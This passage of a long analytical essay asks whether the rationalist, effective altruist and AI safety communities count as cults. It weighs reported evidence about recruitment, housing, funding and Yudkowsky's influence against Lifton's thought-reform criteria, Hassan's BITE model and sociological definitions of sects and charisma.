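# Are the AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities cults? The social-science criteria applied

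## The communities and the criteria applied to them

The rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities are overlapping networks of people who try to reason better, do more good with their money and careers, or stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Critics have called all three communities cults. Critics and defenders use the same few sources in their arguments: a psychiatrist's account of indoctrination in Maoist China, a checklist by a former follower of the Korean religious leader Sun Myung Moon, and the sociology of religious movements that demand a lot from their members.

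Critics who call these communities cults sometimes mean the broad communities and their main institutions (here called "the mainstream"). Sometimes they mean a single organisation, such as Leverage Research, a think tank that hired heavily from among rationalists and effective altruists. At other times they mean an offshoot, a small group that drew members and ideas from the mainstream and then separated from it. The most notorious offshoot is the Zizians, a loose group that Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* connects with six violent deaths. Proof that an offshoot was a cult would be only weak evidence that the mainstream is one, and Leverage could have been a cult even if the mainstream is not.

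### Three overlapping communities

The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*, a magazine essay on the rationalist community and some people who drifted away from it, traces the community to Overcoming Bias, a blog that opened in 2006 with ties to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Its first writers were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. By 2009 Yudkowsky had moved to his own site, LessWrong. His essays on how to think more accurately, which readers call the Sequences, became the community's founding text, and he attracted many more readers with a Harry Potter fan novel of nearly 700,000 words. Slate Star Codex, which a Bay Area psychiatrist started in 2013 under the pen name Scott Alexander, drew similar readers, many of them in science and engineering and willing to argue about almost anything.

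Members of the LessWrong community founded the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley in 2012 to teach rationality techniques in workshops. Yudkowsky's research nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, received more than $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Lightcone Infrastructure now hosts LessWrong and runs Lighthaven, a conference centre. Some rationalists also moved into shared homes, where much of the community's life has taken place.

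Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, opened in Oxford in 2011. Many early members took well-paid jobs in technology or finance to give the money away, often to global health charities. Others worked on risks to humanity's survival. The movement's reputation suffered badly in late 2022, when prosecutors charged one of its richest backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A jury convicted him the next year.

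The AI safety community is harder to define because its members share a task rather than a body of essays or a moral outlook. They work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, in companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies. Many came to the problem through Yudkowsky or EA, but many others did not and would not describe themselves as rationalists.

The communities nonetheless overlap heavily, and have done so from the start. Hostile AI was Yudkowsky's chief interest before there was a rationalist community, and The New Atlantis presents the fan novel as his main means of recruiting people to that cause. None of the three communities keeps a membership roll, so their size depends on who is counted. The people who work at the institutions, attend the meetups or live in the group houses probably number in the thousands, and readers far outnumber them. The community is closely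 connected. Brennan, who is a rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to troubled groups in and around it, including former partners, former clients and the father of a school-age friend of the family. Such closeness makes for candid interviews, but it also means the essay is an insider's account, written with affection for the community.

Many rationalists, Brennan writes, expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less whatever a human mind can) very soon, and expect it to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent that. Anyone who believes this has a reason to put nearly everything else second, including other careers. Mike Blume, who lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recalled getting himself out of bed by thinking that the "lightcone", a physics term used here for all of the future that people alive now can still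 affect, depended on his learning to program. Blume had arrived lonely, depressed and out of work, and Brennan counts him as a success because the house helped him turn his belief in the cause into skills and a steadier life. Others feel the same urgency but lack the talent or the health to become AI researchers or policymakers, and some of them attach themselves to whatever project will accept them.

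The belief that extinction is likely matters to the argument about cults because a cause that outranks everything else can justify almost any sacrifice, and a manipulative leader can exploit that. But someone who reached the belief from the evidence alone would also feel the urgency. The strength of members' belief therefore cannot show whether anyone is controlling them, and critics and defenders have looked for criteria that could.

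### Lifton's eight criteria and three marks

The most quoted criteria come from Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who spent seventeen months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 interviewing people who had left Communist China. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) draws on forty of them: twenty-five Westerners, about half of them missionaries, whom the Chinese authorities had imprisoned, and fifteen Chinese intellectuals who had gone through universities or special "revolutionary colleges". Lifton thought the word "brainwashing" had become nearly useless, because people used it for everything from torture to advertising and imagined an irresistible magic behind it. He preferred "thought reform", a translation of the official Chinese term for a programme that combined confession of past evil with re-education into a new person.

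A French physician whom Lifton calls Dr Vincent spent three and a half years in a Shanghai detention house. Eight cellmates, all well advanced in their own reform, shouted accusations at him by day, and a judge interrogated him by night. He wore chains, ate from a bowl without using his hands, and went eight days and nights without sleep. The pressure then eased, and he began months of group study for ten to sixteen hours a day. A young man he calls Mr Hu had a gentler start. Sympathetic to the Communists, Mr Hu entered a revolutionary university voluntarily and spent the first two weeks making friends. The criticism came later, and it drew on the confidences the students had freely shared.

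Lifton used such cases to identify eight themes that mark what he called ideological totalism, an all-or-nothing belief system together with the environment that enforces it. He meant the themes as standards for judging any environment, not only Chinese ones.

- Milieu control is control over communication, which covers what a person hears from outside and reaches, in the end, into private reflection. Vincent's cellmates wrote down his words, movements and expressions and passed the notes to the prison authorities.
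- Mystical manipulation means that those in charge provoke feelings and behaviour that seem to arise by themselves, and justify this by a higher purpose. At Hu's university the staff arranged meetings at which a student with a lurid past confessed before 3,000 others and thanked the government for making him a new man.
- The demand for purity divides the world into absolute good and absolute evil and treats anything done to remove the evil as moral. Speakers told Hu's class that their privileged backgrounds had "poisoned" them, so that they could not serve the people until they had reformed.
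- The cult of confession carries confession far beyond its religious, legal or therapeutic uses, even to crimes that never happened. By the end of his second day in chains Vincent was inventing an American spy ring and his own place in it.
- Sacred science is the treatment of a doctrine as holy, and so beyond question, and at the same time as scientifically exact. When an instructor called Marxism an everlasting truth, Hu politely replied that it was a guiding principle for one period of history, and he believed that the staff marked him down as an "individualist" from then on.
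- Loading the language is the use of stock phrases that bring thought to an end. "Bourgeois mentality" disposed of a wish for self-expression, an interest in other ideas, or an attempt at balance in political judgment.
- Doctrine over person means that when experience and doctrine conflict, the experience has to give way. Vincent had once told an acquaintance the price of shoes, and he learned to describe this as passing economic intelligence to the Americans.
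- The dispensing of existence is the drawing of a line between people who have a right to exist and people who do not. Chinese courts sentenced some political offenders to die in two years' time unless they made real progress in their reform before then.

These examples are much harsher than anything critics allege about LessWrong or the Centre for Effective Altruism. Lifton himself warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading", since no environment is completely totalist and many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. Totalism also comes and goes within the same movement, and tends to be strongest early on. He thought an environment that comes close to totalism but keeps other paths open can even give people unusual intellectual and emotional depth. But he saw the greatest danger in ideologies with sweeping content and messianic ambitions, and he included scientific organisations,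 along with religious and political ones, among those that could shrink into an exclusive cult. A movement that hopes to save humanity by reasoning correctly at least fits the kind he described.

His evidence also has limits. Most of the Chinese he interviewed were refugees, and many had left because they reacted badly to thought reform. He had no comparison group, such as people who had gone through a strict seminary or an officers' school. His work is a careful clinical description of an extreme, and readers must rely more on their own judgment the further a group is from that extreme.

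Cults became a public worry in the United States only after the book came out. Lifton recalls in a preface to the 1989 edition learning that people were using his chapter on the eight themes to talk recruits out of cults, and that cult leaders were studying it too, apparently to distance their groups from the description. He considers the word "cult" somewhat pejorative but thinks it usable for groups with three marks. Such a group has a charismatic leader, who increasingly replaces the group's original principles as the object of worship. It practises something like thought reform. Those at the top also manipulate its idealistic ordinary members and exploit them for money, sex or other ends.

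People who score a group against the eight themes often forget these marks. The eight themes together cover only one of the marks, thought reform. A group could show every theme and harm its members, and still not be a cult by Lifton's account if it had no worshipped leader and nobody profited from ordinary members. A group with a charismatic founder and devoted readers meets one mark, but the other two would still have to be shown.

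### The BITE model

Steven Hassan's checklist, the most widely used descendant of Lifton's work, grew out of Hassan's own experience in Moon's Unification Church. In his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2020), Hassan recounts that three young women struck up a conversation with him in February 1974, when he was a nineteen-year-old student at Queens College in New York and a girlfriend had just rejected him. They did not tell him that they belonged to a religious group. Within two weeks he believed that Moon was the Messiah. He left college, handed over his bank account, and worked eighteen to twenty-one hours a day without pay.

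He got out after he fell asleep at the wheel of a fundraising van and drove into the back of a lorry at eighty miles an hour. While recovering, he got permission to visit his sister, and his family brought in former members to talk to him. On the fifth day he changed his mind. He says reading about Lifton's eight criteria was central to that change, because he recognised in an account of Chinese prisons what had happened to him, without locks or chains, at an estate in upstate New York.

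Hassan first published the model in 1988. Besides Lifton, he drew on the psychologists Edgar Schein and Margaret Singer and the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West, all of whom had studied Communist indoctrination. From the psychologist Leon Festinger he took the idea that people want their thoughts, feelings and behaviour to agree, so a change in one changes the others. He added information to these three because people act on what they know. The model is called BITE, after the initials of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Hassan found Lifton's version too theoretical and too indebted to psychoanalysis, and wanted a list of observable conduct that families and expert witnesses could use.

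*Undoing Undue Influence and the BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2024), a handout from Hassan's organisation, Freedom of Mind, gives a version of the model with fifty numbered items, half of them under behaviour.

| Heading | Some of the items |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Controlling clothing and hairstyles; filling much of members' time with indoctrination and ritual; requiring permission for major decisions; depriving members of sleep; imprisonment |
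| Information | Withholding or distorting facts; discouraging contact with critics and former members; keeping separate doctrines for insiders and outsiders; having members spy on one another |
| Thought | Teaching black-and-white thinking; using loaded language; forbidding critical questions about the leader or the doctrine; giving members a new name |
| Emotion | Making members feel that every problem is their own fault; swinging between praise and condemnation; instilling a fear of leaving; shunning those who leave |

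Hassan clearly draws on Lifton. He keeps the term "loaded language", lists confession under both information and emotion, and uses "control of information" as a plainer name for milieu control. He adds mostly detail about daily life, and a great deal about leaving. The Westerners Lifton studied were freed when the Chinese government decided to expel them, but Hassan's subjects could in principle have left at any time, so he needed to explain why they stayed. He attributes this to what he calls phobia indoctrination, in which members learn to expect madness, illness or damnation if they leave.

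Hassan is inconsistent about how many criteria a group must meet to count as a cult. In his dissertation he writes that the more criteria a group meets under each heading, the more controlling it is, which suggests counting them. In *The BITE Model* he emphasises the overall effect, writing that control is destructive when the four components together promote dependency and obedience to a leader or cause, and that a few major behaviours under each heading are enough. Freedom of Mind's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, a web page with the same lists, adds that every controlling group shares some items, including deception, teaching members to distrust critics and former members, and making them afraid to question or leave.

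The test of overall effect is better because the items differ so much in severity. They include murder, but also using rewards and punishments to change behaviour, which every school and employer does, and the list gives them no weights. *The Truth Please About Steven Hassan*, published in Bitter Winter, a magazine hostile to the anti-cult movement, objects that indicators this broad could fit many religious, political or corporate groups. Anyone who applies the model honestly has to say which items a group meets and how severely, because a total out of fifty would be close to meaningless on its own. Hassan has also tried to support the model with a statistical survey.

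### Sects, charisma and the word "cult"

Sociologists of religion start instead by asking how a group relates to the society around it, and leave open whether it harms anyone. In the classic scheme of Max Weber and Ernst Troeltsch, a church is a group that people are mostly born into. It accepts the surrounding society and tolerates less committed members. A sect is a group that people choose to join and must qualify for. It has stricter standards and is in conflict with the surrounding society. Later sociologists tended to keep "sect" for groups that break away from an existing religion, and to use "cult" for groups that introduce something new.

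The word "cult" has two different meanings. Rudin and Rudin (1991), in *The Effect of Religious Cults On Western Mainstream Religion*, summarise the sociologists' definition as a deviant group, in tension with society, that offers its followers something radically different. The Rudins themselves define a cult as a group that manipulates, mistreats and exploits its followers and misrepresents itself to them and to outsiders. A harmless group with startling ideas could be a cult under the sociological definition. The Rudins' definition would exclude that group but include an old and respectable denomination that systematically deceived its members. Much of the quarrel over whether rationalists are a cult consists of one person using the word in the sociological sense and another hearing it in the Rudins' sense.

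Partly for this reason, many scholars prefer "new religious movement", which describes a group's age and type without judging it. They also avoid "cult" because its definitions vary widely and some of the proposed traits also occur in mainstream groups, as *Understanding Cult Membership* notes. The word also implies brainwashing, and scholars dispute whether brainwashing of that kind exists. According to Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults*, most sociologists and scholars of religion hold that people join such groups because of what they think about them, while many mental-health professionals favour a psychodynamic explanation, based on a person's inner needs and conflicts. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, adds that gurus and therapists compete for some of the same clients, and that therapists had found work treating "cult victims". He also grants that movements which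 take over the whole of a follower's life can create strong dependency and leave followers open to exploitation.

Rudin and Rudin object to the neutral term "new religious movement" because they think it draws attention away from abuses and covers so many groups that careful discussion becomes nearly impossible. They have a point, but one can name the abuse without using the word "cult". The neutral term has another drawback here, since most members of these communities do not think they belong to a religion. "High-demand group" avoids both difficulties. It means a group that asks a lot of its members' time, money, conduct or belief, and it leaves open whether those demands do harm.

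Weber also contributed the idea of charismatic authority to the debate. He distinguished three reasons people accept someone's right to lead them: law and office, as with a judge; custom, as with a hereditary king; and belief in the leader's exceptional gifts, as with a prophet or a war hero. The third is charismatic authority. Charisma in this sense is a relation between leader and followers rather than a personality trait, and it lasts only as long as the followers recognise the gift. It need not be sinister, since many reformers and founders have had it. But it has fewer built-in limits than the other two, because a leader whose followers trust his insight above the rules can change the rules, while officeholders are bound by rules and kings by custom.

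The sociologists' account also overlaps with Lifton's on charisma, since a charismatic leader is one of his three marks. In *The Group Psychology of Mass Madness*, a study of the mass deaths at Jonestown in Guyana, Ulman and Abse (1983) argue that neither the leader's personality nor the followers' characters can explain such a group alone, and that the interaction between them has to be studied. For the rationalists, this means that Yudkowsky's own conduct is at most half of what matters, and the rest is what readers want from him. Brennan describes him as uninterested in running a cult and surrounded by people who disagree with him, but also describes newcomers who arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will remake their minds and give them a part in saving the world.

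### Unusual, demanding or coercive

A checklist can conflate whether a group is unusual, whether it is demanding, and whether it is coercive. Hassan's behaviour heading, for example, includes distinctive clothing, which makes a group look strange; long hours of group activity, which make it demanding; and imprisonment, which makes it coercive. A monastery could meet the clothing and time items, and so have two marks against it, without coercing anyone.

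The rationalists are plainly unusual compared with the people around them. The New Atlantis describes a "Secular Solstice" in New York where people put out battery-operated candles one after another, then meditated on death and the non-existence of God. It also mentions a group that settles restaurant bills by a weighted game of chance. Some of the group houses are polyamorous. None of this shows whether members can say no, and even critics of cults mostly agree. *Cults, Coercion, and Contumely*, an article about West's work, separates totalist cults from unorthodox but fairly harmless groups by their practices, not their beliefs. An ordinary appearance doesn't prove that all is well either. Freedom of Mind stresses that people under heavy control may live in their own homes, raise children and hold nine-to-five jobs.

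The communities also score fairly high, at least in places, on demandingness, meaning what a group asks of its members and how much they give. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told The New Atlantis that he had screened potential friends for whether they would make good allies in work on existential risk, and that crushing depression and illness made him reconsider. This is one person's account, and it concerns demands he made on himself as much as any the Centre made on him. Many respectable institutions ask for as much, including hospitals that train surgeons and orchestras that train violinists.

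Lifton distinguishes coercion from other approaches to changing people by its message. In coercion, the message is that you must change, or else. In exhortation, it is that you should change if you are a moral person, and in therapy, it is that you can change if you want to be well and will accept guidance. Effective altruism's appeal to give more or take up a more useful career is exhortation in this sense, and so is Yudkowsky's call to work on AI. Lifton's "or else" can be anything from death to social ostracism, so a group that does not physically confine its members can still coerce them if those who dissent lose everyone they know.

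Singer instead drew the line by what people know when they agree. In a table that Hassan reproduces, she compares education, advertising, propaganda, indoctrination and thought reform along nine dimensions. Indoctrination, as she uses the word, is authoritarian, hierarchical, largely one-way and backed by discipline, but it rests on a contract and does not deceive, so recruits know what to expect. Thought reform hides its purpose, moves people one step at a time, and tries to keep them permanently. A group can therefore be demanding and still be open about its demands. Hassan complained less that the Unification Church asked for eighteen hours a day than that the women who recruited him did not mention the church.

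The two tests do not always agree. Someone may join with full knowledge, which passes Singer's test, and later find that leaving would mean losing a job, a home and a marriage, which fails Lifton's. Exhortation can also be hard to separate from coercion. Even in China, the clearest case on record, Lifton found it extremely difficult to say where one ended and the other began, because exhortation works on guilt and shame, which can punish a person even when they are alone. The sociologist Janja Lalich, seemingly with such difficulties in mind, tells readers of *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* not to treat her list of warning signs as a "cult scale" or a definitive checklist, but to use it to decide whether there is cause for concern. Where there is, it helps to know what the group told people before they joined, what happened to those who refused a request, and what became of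 those who left.

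## The case that the criteria fit

The charge reached a wide readership in August 2025, when Cade Metz called Lighthaven, the rationalists' Berkeley conference centre, a "modern day temple" in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*. Metz quoted Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who had watched the rationalist and EA communities grow there for a decade. Epstein said that, with billions of dollars at stake and lives transformed by one group's eccentric vision, the group would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult. He added that cultish religions get people to ignore their common sense about present problems and focus on "some fantastical future".

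Lifton and Hassan were concerned with what a group does to its own members, not with its money or influence. Epstein's remark about the fantastical future comes closer to their criteria, but it fits effective altruism only in part. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) note that many EA organisations have shifted from global poverty to AI, but they also describe a movement that meets present needs by paying for bed nets and deworming pills. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein criticises the whole tech world's fixation on AI, not just these communities.

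More detailed cases come from people closer to the communities. *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult* is a post on LessWrong itself. *Is EA a cult?* appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and is by a member who writes as nadavb. In *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, published in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, a student looks back on meeting the movement as a teenager.

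### Yudkowsky's authority

People meet at Lighthaven every Tuesday to read and discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study", according to The New York Times. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent the summer of 2024 there on a training programme, had discovered the community at fourteen through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. She remembered roses and stone cherubs along the path, and a locked door with a sign that read "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office". "All of this feels mythic," she said. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) tells the community's history under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles".

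Gyges (2026) makes the harshest version of the claim in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, arguing that AI safety has a sex cult at its centre, started by a fan-fiction author, and that everyone else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for it. Gyges cites a post in which an OpenAI employee known as Roon used the phrase "sex cult" about Yudkowsky and his circle. The post is an insult from someone at a company whose work Yudkowsky wants to stop, and it doesn't describe how anyone was treated. In the same exchange, Roon called Yudkowsky "a good man" and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century.

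Gyges's claim about influence is better supported. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI division, to Peter Thiel when they needed money. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". But charismatic authority brings obedience as well as influence, and Yudkowsky can command little obedience. Altman, the usual example of his influence, took up his subject but went on to build the kind of technology that Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build.

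Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences, seems to have little authority inside the community. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community-building throughout, from Benton House to Lightcone, and rarely directs his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Several of Brennan's interviewees still thought that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult. Some newcomers hope to remake their minds and help save the world. The essays implicitly promise both, and Brennan says flatly that the promise is false. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the troubled groups, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts do "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

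Deference is spread more widely in EA, where newer members defer to more experienced ones. Brennan says the movement has often criticised this habit in itself. The critics therefore have evidence of a canon that rationalists in many cities share, and of a reverence that Joseph felt at one site in Berkeley, but much less evidence that anyone in the mainstream gives orders and is obeyed.

### Survival depends on us, and soon

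On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for the Secular Solstice. A choir of twenty-eight sang, and the chandeliers dimmed as the songs and speeches grew more sombre. Raymond Arnold, who created the holiday and now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought it might be the last Solstice. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that the guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that Arnold has earnestly described himself as a "village priest".

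In *Is EA a cult?*, nadavb writes that to a stranger this outlook sounds like a claim that ordinary people are blind to the danger, that effective altruists have a special role in preventing the apocalypse, and that only incredible efforts can save the world. The outlook also makes recruitment urgent. Cherwell quotes an estimate by 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation, that the EA community could do as much good as cutting the risk of human extinction by 1 to 10 per cent, though the organisation calls its figures "extremely rough and uncertain". Someone who accepts even the low end can see recruiting a new member as saving lives, as missionaries see conversion as saving souls.

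The Solstice evidence comes from one city, although smaller gatherings take place in several countries. Even in that hall, people disagreed. Anna Tchetchetkine, who helps direct the choir, said she was "not as doomy as Ray". Yudkowsky stood up and told the audience that going insane because the world is ending "is a skill issue". Arnold wrote afterwards that a Solstice about AI pessimism had been important to do once but would not be healthy as a habit, which suggests he did not want frightened followers.

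Metz's own claim was stronger than anything in the ceremony. He called the community's worries about AI "near-religious", and in an audio commentary he said that the case for AI soon matching the human brain was "an argument based on faith". ZMD challenged him in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Metz answered that nobody knows how to build such a system and that trend lines sometimes stop. ZMD replied that an uncertain argument from evidence differs from a leap of faith. ZMD also pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who left Google to warn about AI and whose own impression, which did not come from rationalist fiction, put the existential threat above 50 per cent.

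ZMD had the stronger argument in the exchange, and AI progress since then has weakened Metz's point further. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed within hours and put his own estimate above one in ten within a decade. A critic can answer that Anthropic is full of people from these communities, but it is harder to explain Hinton's views that way.

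In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The same day, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence. Prosecutors have charged a twenty-year-old man who frequented an anti-AI chat server and had cited Yudkowsky's influence in an interview. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Whatever a court decides, one man's case is poor evidence about how the communities treat their members.

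### Work, money, homes and partners

The critics' evidence is strongest on closed networks. Joseph told The New York Times that gatherings such as MATS, a research training programme held at Lighthaven each summer, are a more important way into AI safety than academia. Researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose the participants. Lighthaven cost $16.5 million. According to a legal complaint, the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, and from Bankman-Fried, whose share was later returned under a court settlement. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist who has studied both movements, told Metz that they had built an ecosystem to "spread, amplify and validate their ideology".

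Family ties connect some of the same institutions. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, and was an early backer of Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. According to nadavb, effective altruists often live and socialise mostly with one another, some of them in subsidised housing, and some want their romantic partners to be effective altruists too. Scott Alexander has described living on a street with five other rationalist families and a small rationalist school.

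Academic writers have noticed the closeness too. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes an "epistemic community", a network of people who produce knowledge together, in which community building and knowledge production reinforce each other. Online forums and career advice are part of this process. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the AI safety community dynamic but "insular", with its own terminology and sources. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

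All this gives the network power over a member even if nobody means to use it. If a person's manager, landlord, funder and former partner are all friends, a quarrel with one of them can spread to the rest, and nobody has to say Lifton's "or else" aloud. The shared housing and dating are most intense in the Bay Area, though group houses have also appeared in cities such as New York and Boston. Funding and hiring ties reach across much of the AI safety field, including people who have never lived in a group house or read the Sequences.

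Brennan replies that people in the network disagree about what matters most to them. Brennan told Religion News Service that they regularly go to parties where about half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct. Those guests date, hire and house one another, but they are evidently not keeping bad news from each other. Joseph went through the summer programme and works at McGill University and Meta. The network looks closed in the way a small profession in a small town is. That can be bad for someone who wants to report a powerful colleague, but it falls well short of the milieu control Lifton described.

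### Recruitment and jargon

The student who wrote in Cherwell went in 2022 to Leaf, a ten-day summer school at an Oxford college for teenagers likely to get into top universities. Leaf spent more than £2,000 on each participant, on restaurant meals, bowling and escape rooms as well as teaching. It also showed them promotional videos that presented Bankman-Fried as "nothing short of a saint", months before his arrest. The writer was barely seventeen and had first heard of EA about a month earlier when, at a Berlin conference centre, someone asked the group whether EA was really a cult. The others nodded, and most cheerfully admitted to a quasi-religious fanaticism about their hosts.

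The writer thinks people compare EA to a cult partly because it has its own "metalanguage" and a distinct way of making decisions, with examples such as cause prioritisation, expected value and diminishing marginal utility. The last two are ordinary economics terms, and the writer calls the reasoning behind all three useful and perhaps vital for deciding where charity money should go. Rationalists have more private words, such as "lightcone". Special vocabulary is common across all three communities, but there is little evidence that it stops people thinking, as Lifton's loaded language does. Another Leaf graduate remembers "intense debates" about how to do good. A third found the EA approach "far too numerical" and short on empathy, which is a better criticism because it concerns what the vocabulary leaves out.

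The recruiting is more troubling than the jargon. Seventeen-year-olds were weighing the end of the world in one-hour sessions, funded by people who hoped to steer the students' careers. Yet the article ends with the writer's fear that too many participants were careerists who wanted essay prizes and free trips to European capitals, and that the moral lesson never sank in, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint one expects about a cult. The writer is no longer formally involved, remains a vegetarian because of Leaf, and mentions no pressure to stay. Jamie Harris, Leaf's director, replied that alumni were raising money for cost-effective charities and researching how governments could make better decisions. The account covers one programme, in a year when EA had a great deal of money to spend.

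In *Is EA a cult?*, nadavb describes a similar approach across the movement: free books, paid travel for newcomers, outreach to university students and increasingly to high schools, and encouragement to give away at least 10 per cent of one's income. Many readers agreed in the comments, but nadavb told one of them that all of it rested on intuition and anecdote. nadavb argues that a stranger who came away thinking EA was a cult would not be crazy, but does not think it is one in the extreme sense.

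### Knowing what outsiders do not

*Yes, Rationalism is a Cult* defines a cult as an ideology that wins support through "anti-epistemology", which makes believers less likely to notice its inconsistencies. LessWrong gives established users more voting power, so a view such as selfish egoism is downvoted out of sight. The author says that effective altruists always introduce their movement with the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment, in which anyone who would save a child in front of them seems bound to help distant strangers too. In the author's account, newcomers who realise that they care far more about their own family leave, "muttering, 'cult'", while others accept the conclusion without noticing that it contradicts what they value.

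The author does not think anyone designed this. Weighted voting raises the quality of posts, and Peter Singer's drowning child is an easy way to explain an unfamiliar idea. Commenters objected that the definition would cover almost any group, including a supermarket that claims to have the best deals. The author largely agreed, suggested a score of 5 out of 10 for rationalism against 9 for Mormonism, and said that rationalism matters more than a supermarket because it can change a person's career or cost them a fifth of their wealth. That argument addresses how much the ideas demand of people but leaves open whether anyone is hiding anything. With a definition this broad, the word "cult" also loses most of its meaning.

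There is better evidence that members feel they see what others miss. Duncan describes a subculture that believes it thinks more clearly than everyone else. Taylor told Brennan that many rationalists regard mainstream ways of forming beliefs, including ordinary trust in scientific experts, as very bad and conclude that they should work things out for themselves. The community also had forbidden knowledge in one early episode. Yudkowsky deleted the 2010 LessWrong post that introduced Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it, and banned discussion of the idea on the site for several years.

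The ban is the closest the mainstream has come to information control, and it covered one topic on one website. The central doctrine is public, and Yudkowsky has put it in a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members can also be frank about their limited expertise. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said of EA's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught" and that critics had been right to object. Another asked how far a smart person without expertise can get by reading. Members' sense that they see further than others has also sometimes been justified. Brennan points out that rationalists were right early about COVID-19 and were among the first to warn about AI.

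### A religion, according to some scholars

In the past two years, academics have more often asked whether these movements resemble a religion than whether they are cults. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that seven overlapping ideologies, including rationalism, EA and longtermism, drive the race to build human-level AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres, who once belonged to these movements and now takes the label "ardent apostate", calls the bundle a "secular religion" that promises immortality and a paradise without suffering. Torres also compares the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, to the Rapture.

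Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and ignores much of AI's history. Another drawback for anyone using it against the rationalists is that Torres counts the accelerationists as part of the same faith, which would make Andreessen a fellow believer of the people he calls an apocalypse cult. Brennan objects to that grouping because Andreessen expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone.

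Other scholars apply the comparison even more widely. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, describe a "new breed of prophets" in the AI industry who offer promises as well as warnings. Suzanne van Geuns, a religious studies scholar, discusses Andreessen, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). Van Geuns thinks the term "secular religion" helps show where people place their hopes but is useless for exposing them, and warns that the desire to rescue people seen as dupes usually obscures more than it reveals.

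Taillandier and colleagues mention the "secular religion" label but portray a philanthropic movement whose members want to redirect whole fields of research and disagree about how to do it. Their material on AI includes 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in EA, existential-risk research and transhumanism, and 15 later ones on AI safety. One interviewee, asked about the expected values that longtermists rely on, called them "kind of like magic numbers". Manidis and Qureshi, in *Rented Virtue*, find a doctrine, a shared language and apocalyptic urgency in EA. But they think it lacks the one thing that makes a religion work, a lifelong discipline that forms people and does not let them leave. Under Hassan's model, one would expect a cult to have such a discipline.

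### The evidence under Lifton's headings

Most of these critics do not base their arguments on Lifton's criteria, which are stricter than their names suggest. The ratings below show how well the evidence on the mainstream communities fits each criterion as he defined it. They exclude Leverage Research and the breakaway groups.

| Lifton's criterion | What critics cite, and where | Strength |
|---|---|---|
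| Milieu control | Weighted voting and the Basilisk ban on LessWrong; shared work and housing, mainly in the Bay Area | Weak. Members read outside sources and argue with one another freely |
| Mystical manipulation | The staging of the Berkeley Solstice; Leaf's free meals and outings in Oxford | Weak. The Solstice audience knew what kind of evening it was |
| Demand for purity | Across EA, pressure to give 10 per cent or more and to choose a career by its impact | Weak to moderate. Some members feel real guilt, but few divide the world into good and evil people |
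| Cult of confession | At the Center for Applied Rationality, a line between teaching, management and therapy that Brennan says was sometimes blurred in the past | Very weak. The centre mostly tests techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each |
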